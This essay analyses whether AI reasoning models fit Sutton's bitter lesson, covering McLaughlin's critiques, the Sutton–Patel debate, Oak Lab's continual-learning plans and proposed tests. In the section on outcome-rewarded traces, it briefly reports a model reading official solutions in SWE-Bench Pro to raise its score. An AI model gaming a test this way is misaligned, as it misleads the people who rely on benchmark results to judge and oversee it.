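In his late 2024 essay *The Problem with Reasoners*, McLaughlin wrote that o1 had proved him right about longer thinking, but argued that models like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". An early version of o1 did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and cost six times as much. He also compared the traces that an early version of R1 and an ordinary Claude model wrote before composing a haiku, and could not tell which model had the special training, though a single poem is weak evidence.

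Later results partly support him. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, larger token budgets raised scores in advanced mathematics but hardly changed scores on medical advice. Extra computation seems to help most where answers are easy to check. But R1-Zero also improved on questions about obscure facts, though its reinforcement learning included no such questions, so some of the benefit transfers.

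His second objection was that o1's traces stopped at around 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's researchers told him that more reinforcement learning would fix this, and he replied that this might produce a model that could only do mathematics. He was wrong about this. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the 2026 mathematics results each took at least 100 times as many tokens, although some of those tokens may have gone into parallel attempts. Meanwhile, the best models improved on the broad mix of benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

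He had a better point about how the extra training affects users. Stockfish can analyse a position for ten seconds or ten months without retraining. If a language model needs more reinforcement learning before it can use a longer trace, its users must again wait for a new model. On FrontierMath, developers did extend the range of useful budgets by releasing new models.

McLaughlin also warned that better reasoning without larger models would leave AI at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy and feedback on essays. He doubted that GPT-4.5 would ever appear, but it was out by April 2025. That month, Willison (2025) posted a comment that called the model disappointing and concluded that size no longer helped without reasoning training. OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining in 2026 makes that conclusion look premature. Developers went on to improve both pretraining and reasoning, so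 McLaughlin's warning about improving reasoning alone was never directly tested.

### Sutton's objection to language models

In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models follow the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they are a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and then lose to systems that gather their own data from experience. Language models would then be another case in which human knowledge helped at first but later held researchers back.

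Sutton also objects to what language models learn. An agent that predicts the result of its own action can compare the prediction with what happens. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, which Sutton does not regard as a prediction about the world. He adds that an ordinary conversation gives the model no feedback on what the right reply would have been.

Patel suggested that a pretrained model could still serve as a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses for reinforcement learning to improve. Sutton rejected this, saying that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that pretraining does not define what makes one reply truer or better than another.

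That objection applies only to pretraining. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards defines a right answer, and Patel pointed out that a model trained this way had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is "more like standard planning", and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. In the empirical world, he said, an agent first has to learn what its actions lead to.

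He explained the distinction further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026. In Go, the rules give the position after each move, and in a formal proof, Lean gives the state after each step. Sutton said his field had no examples of systems that learn their own model of what each action leads to and then plan with it. He allowed that there might be a counterexample, and MuZero seems to be one. His colleague Khurram Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered. MuZero doesn't meet that condition, since it plans one move at a time.

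Sutton exempted mathematics in 2025, so the proofs of 2026 do not refute him. Software is a harder case for his view. A coding agent acts on a real program and uses the result to choose its next step, and the program may behave in ways that nobody wrote down. Patel cited improvements in coding agents as evidence that language models generalise. Sutton answered that nothing in the training algorithm makes a network generalise well, and that researchers adjust their systems until the systems generalise. He added that these models are poor scientific evidence because nobody knows what data they were trained on.

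### Whether a human starting point locks researchers in

Patel agreed that most computation will eventually go into learning from experience, but asked why that learning couldn't begin with a language model. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle prevents it. He objected that in every earlier case, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then switched to scalable methods, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people become attached to the knowledge-based approach.

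AlphaGo is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim. DeepMind first trained it on human games, and within about two years the same group had built AlphaZero, which used no human games and played better. Starting with human knowledge did not stop the researchers from discarding it. Stockfish fits Sutton's account better, because its developers gave up their hand-written evaluation only after Leela had beaten Stockfish.

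Go was also unusually easy to learn from scratch, whereas a language model without pretraining would almost never earn a first reward. This is the best argument for Patel's position, and Sutton did not address it directly in the interview. He could respond that an agent that predicts what it will observe next gets feedback from every observation, even if it never earns a reward, and that it can begin with simple actions instead of long answers.

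The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel said that they begin by imitating the people around them, while Sutton said that infants try things out without anyone showing them which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this account but called such imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He said that "if we understood a squirrel," we would be almost all the way to human intelligence.

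Both could be right about people. Trial and error may be the more basic process, but the knowledge needed to hunt seals or prove theorems may still take too much effort for each learner to rediscover. An engineer who wants a useful system soon has reason to copy that knowledge, whether or not it is basic to intelligence.

Patel's summary of Sutton's view puts less weight on imitation and more on the fact that language models do not learn on the job, because their parameters stay fixed during use. Patel noted that a model can abandon a failed approach partway through a trace, so it does adapt within its context. But that adaptation is lost when the context ends, and Sutton wants what a model learns from experience to change its network.

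### Learning from experience

Sutton describes an agent with four parts:

- **Perception** builds the agent's sense of its current situation.
- **A policy** chooses what to do.
- **A value function** predicts how well things will turn out in the long run.
- **A transition model** predicts what each action will lead to.

The value function lets such an agent learn before it knows the final result. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece and raises the estimate to 65%. The 15-point rise immediately reinforces the capture. This is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in a trace the same credit once the answer is known.

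The transition model is meant to address the problem Ord described, that rewards carry too little information. Sutton's agent would also learn from everything it observes, of which the reward would be a small part.

Sutton's approach depends on training a good value function, which has been difficult for language, as DeepSeek-AI found when it tried tree search. His approach has to do this for even more open-ended tasks. With a startup that may take ten years to pay off, for example, the agent would need to recognise progress along the way.

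In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents of this kind. The project grew out of the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme from 2022. Its second step is continual deep learning, in which a network keeps updating its parameters while in use. Later steps concern abstraction. To plan a trip to another city, for example, an agent has to treat "take a flight" as a single action, without predicting every muscle movement, and it has to discover such actions for itself. Sutton and his former student David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, made a more general case for learning from experience in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

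The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. If a developer updates a whole network on one new example, the change can damage what the network learned earlier. Some companies avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating the model in batches. Javed believes the coding company Cursor does this for its autocomplete model. But a single user still can't teach that model something only they need.

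Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. Each parameter would have its own learned step size, so that most of the network barely changes when a new example arrives. The network would also keep gaining new units with random parameters. In ordinary training, a network's parameters are random only at the start, and Sutton says this initial variety gets used up. His group's algorithm for adding new units, continual backprop, appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

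Continual backprop is a published result about one part of the problem, but Sutton and Javed reported no results for the whole design in the interview. Their target is a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed called impossible with current technology. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about 100-fold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would reach the target in a decade. Javed believes the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he gave no demonstration.

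Oak Lab's position on pretraining is milder than Sutton's remarks to Patel suggest. Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they want, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and put language models at 20% to 25% of intelligence. The remaining dispute is whether developers can add continual learning to existing models. Javed thinks they can't, because his algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. Developers would therefore have to use those algorithms to train a new foundation model from the beginning.

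### The lesson applied to each component

In the 2026 interview, Sutton summed up his lesson as a preference for methods that scale with computation "rather than scaling with human input". By this test, some parts of a reasoning system fit the lesson much better than others.

| Component | What improves it | What people supply | Has something more general replaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts | Better wording or a better model | Examples and instructions | Largely |
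| Human scores for steps | More human judgements | Every judgement | Largely, in training |
| Hand-built tree search | Computation, if the judge is reliable | The definition of a step, the branching rules and often the judge | Mostly in language, but not in chess |
| Outcome-rewarded traces | Computation and new tasks | Problems, answers and checking programs | No |
| Pretraining on human text | Computation and better text | Nearly all the material | Only in games and narrow puzzles |

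Prompts quickly followed Sutton's pattern. The worked examples that helped PaLM in 2022 didn't improve as computers got faster, and reasoning models now write out their steps without them. Where detailed instructions still help, a model can write them. One system for ARC puzzles used Grok 4 to draft and revise its own instructions, which made prompt writing a kind of search.

Getting more human scores for reasoning steps takes more human labour, and covering a new field takes many new judgements. Computation can replace much of this work. Bachmann and colleagues' method finishes each partial trace 128 times, so it scores a 20-step trace with 2,560 completions and no human judgement of any step. The only human contribution it needs is a known final answer for each problem.

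Tree search is hard to classify because it is a form of search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, but it also relies on human knowledge. People decide what counts as a step, how many to try and how to score them. A model that produces a single trace learns to handle these decisions in training, and DeepSeek-AI got further that way than with its tree search. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that the models used as judges are the main bottleneck in tree-search systems.

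That looks like a general method replacing a hand-designed one, but game search still has a better record of improving with more computation. No published result for a single reasoning trace is comparable to MuZero's 100-fold extrapolation in Go. Programs with hand-designed search remain the best where the rules are exact and evaluating a position takes little computation, as in chess.

**Outcome-rewarded traces** fit the lesson well wherever a program can check the answer. In the analysis by Setlur and colleagues, the advantage of learning from rewards over copying an expert grows with the token budget, which is the sort of long-run advantage Sutton had in mind. The approach is limited by the supply of things to reward. Breunig notes that all of Sutton's historical cases had clear objectives, such as winning a game or matching a transcript, while most organisations have trouble saying what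 they want. McLaughlin gives the example of a model trained on a teacher's grades for philosophy essays, which would never surpass the teacher.

A poorly specified objective can also reward the wrong behaviour. Breunig points out that finding a trick to win at chess does no harm, because the rules leave no loopholes. Software tests have looser rules. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solutions in SWE-Bench Pro more often at higher effort, so part of its improvement from more computation came from a gap in the test.

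The evidence on **pretraining** is the most mixed. Pretraining uses more computation than any other component, and OpenAI's prediction loss was falling faster in 2026 than ever before, but it also contains the most human knowledge. In Patel and Han's experiments on small models, better datasets saved more computation than better designs, so progress has depended on both the choice of human text and the scale of training.

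Synthetic data could reduce that dependence, but Sutton calls it "a big mistake". Javed says that human experts decide which synthetic data is good. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, the experts would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them.

Javed's argument is weaker where a program can check the answers. DeepSeek-AI filtered synthetic traces for correct answers without needing an expert to judge each one. People chose the questions, but the next model was trained on an earlier model's own successes. In mathematics, this is already close to learning from experience. In fields where no program can check whether a result is good, his question still has no general answer.

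### What could prove each reading wrong

If reasoning traces are learned search, a model's accuracy should keep rising as its traces grow past the budget used in training. A developer could test this by giving one finished model 100 times that budget in a single trace and measuring whether accuracy keeps rising at the predicted rate. If models gained almost nothing on any kind of task, traces might still be useful, but they would not scale as MuZero's search did. The public experiments with small models went no further than 16 times the training budget, which is too little to settle the question.

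Sutton gave no date for his forecast that learning from experience will supersede language models, so a few more years of progress by language models cannot refute it. Comparing the two approaches at equal computation could also mislead. Suppose an agent built on a language model scores 60% and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in computation, while an agent that learned from nothing scores 10% and gains 15. The second is far behind now but would catch up after five tenfold increases, when both would score 85%. The rates of improvement matter more than the current scores, and no one has measured them for open-ended tasks.

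Javed's claims are easier to test. If a developer updates an existing language model for months on one user's stream of experience without serious forgetting, Javed is wrong that continual learning requires starting again. Success at a large laboratory would also undermine his claim that these laboratories are locked in by their products. Weak early results from Oak Lab would be weaker evidence against him, because he expects a new approach to perform worse before it performs better.

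Patel's view would be much harder to defend if an agent trained without human text overtook pretrained ones in a field like software or scientific research, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo. A developer could get an earlier indication from a smaller experiment by pretraining two models, one on much less human text, and giving both increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If the gap in performance closed, the extra text would have been a head start that computation can replace. If the gap stayed the same or widened, human knowledge would be contributing something that reinforcement learning does not recover.

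Experiments can't settle some versions of the debate, because the answer depends on how the lesson is defined. If every method that uses a lot of computation fits the lesson, then language models fit it by definition. If any human knowledge disqualifies a method, then even AlphaZero is disqualified, because it was given the rules of its games. Sutton holds neither view. He told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70.
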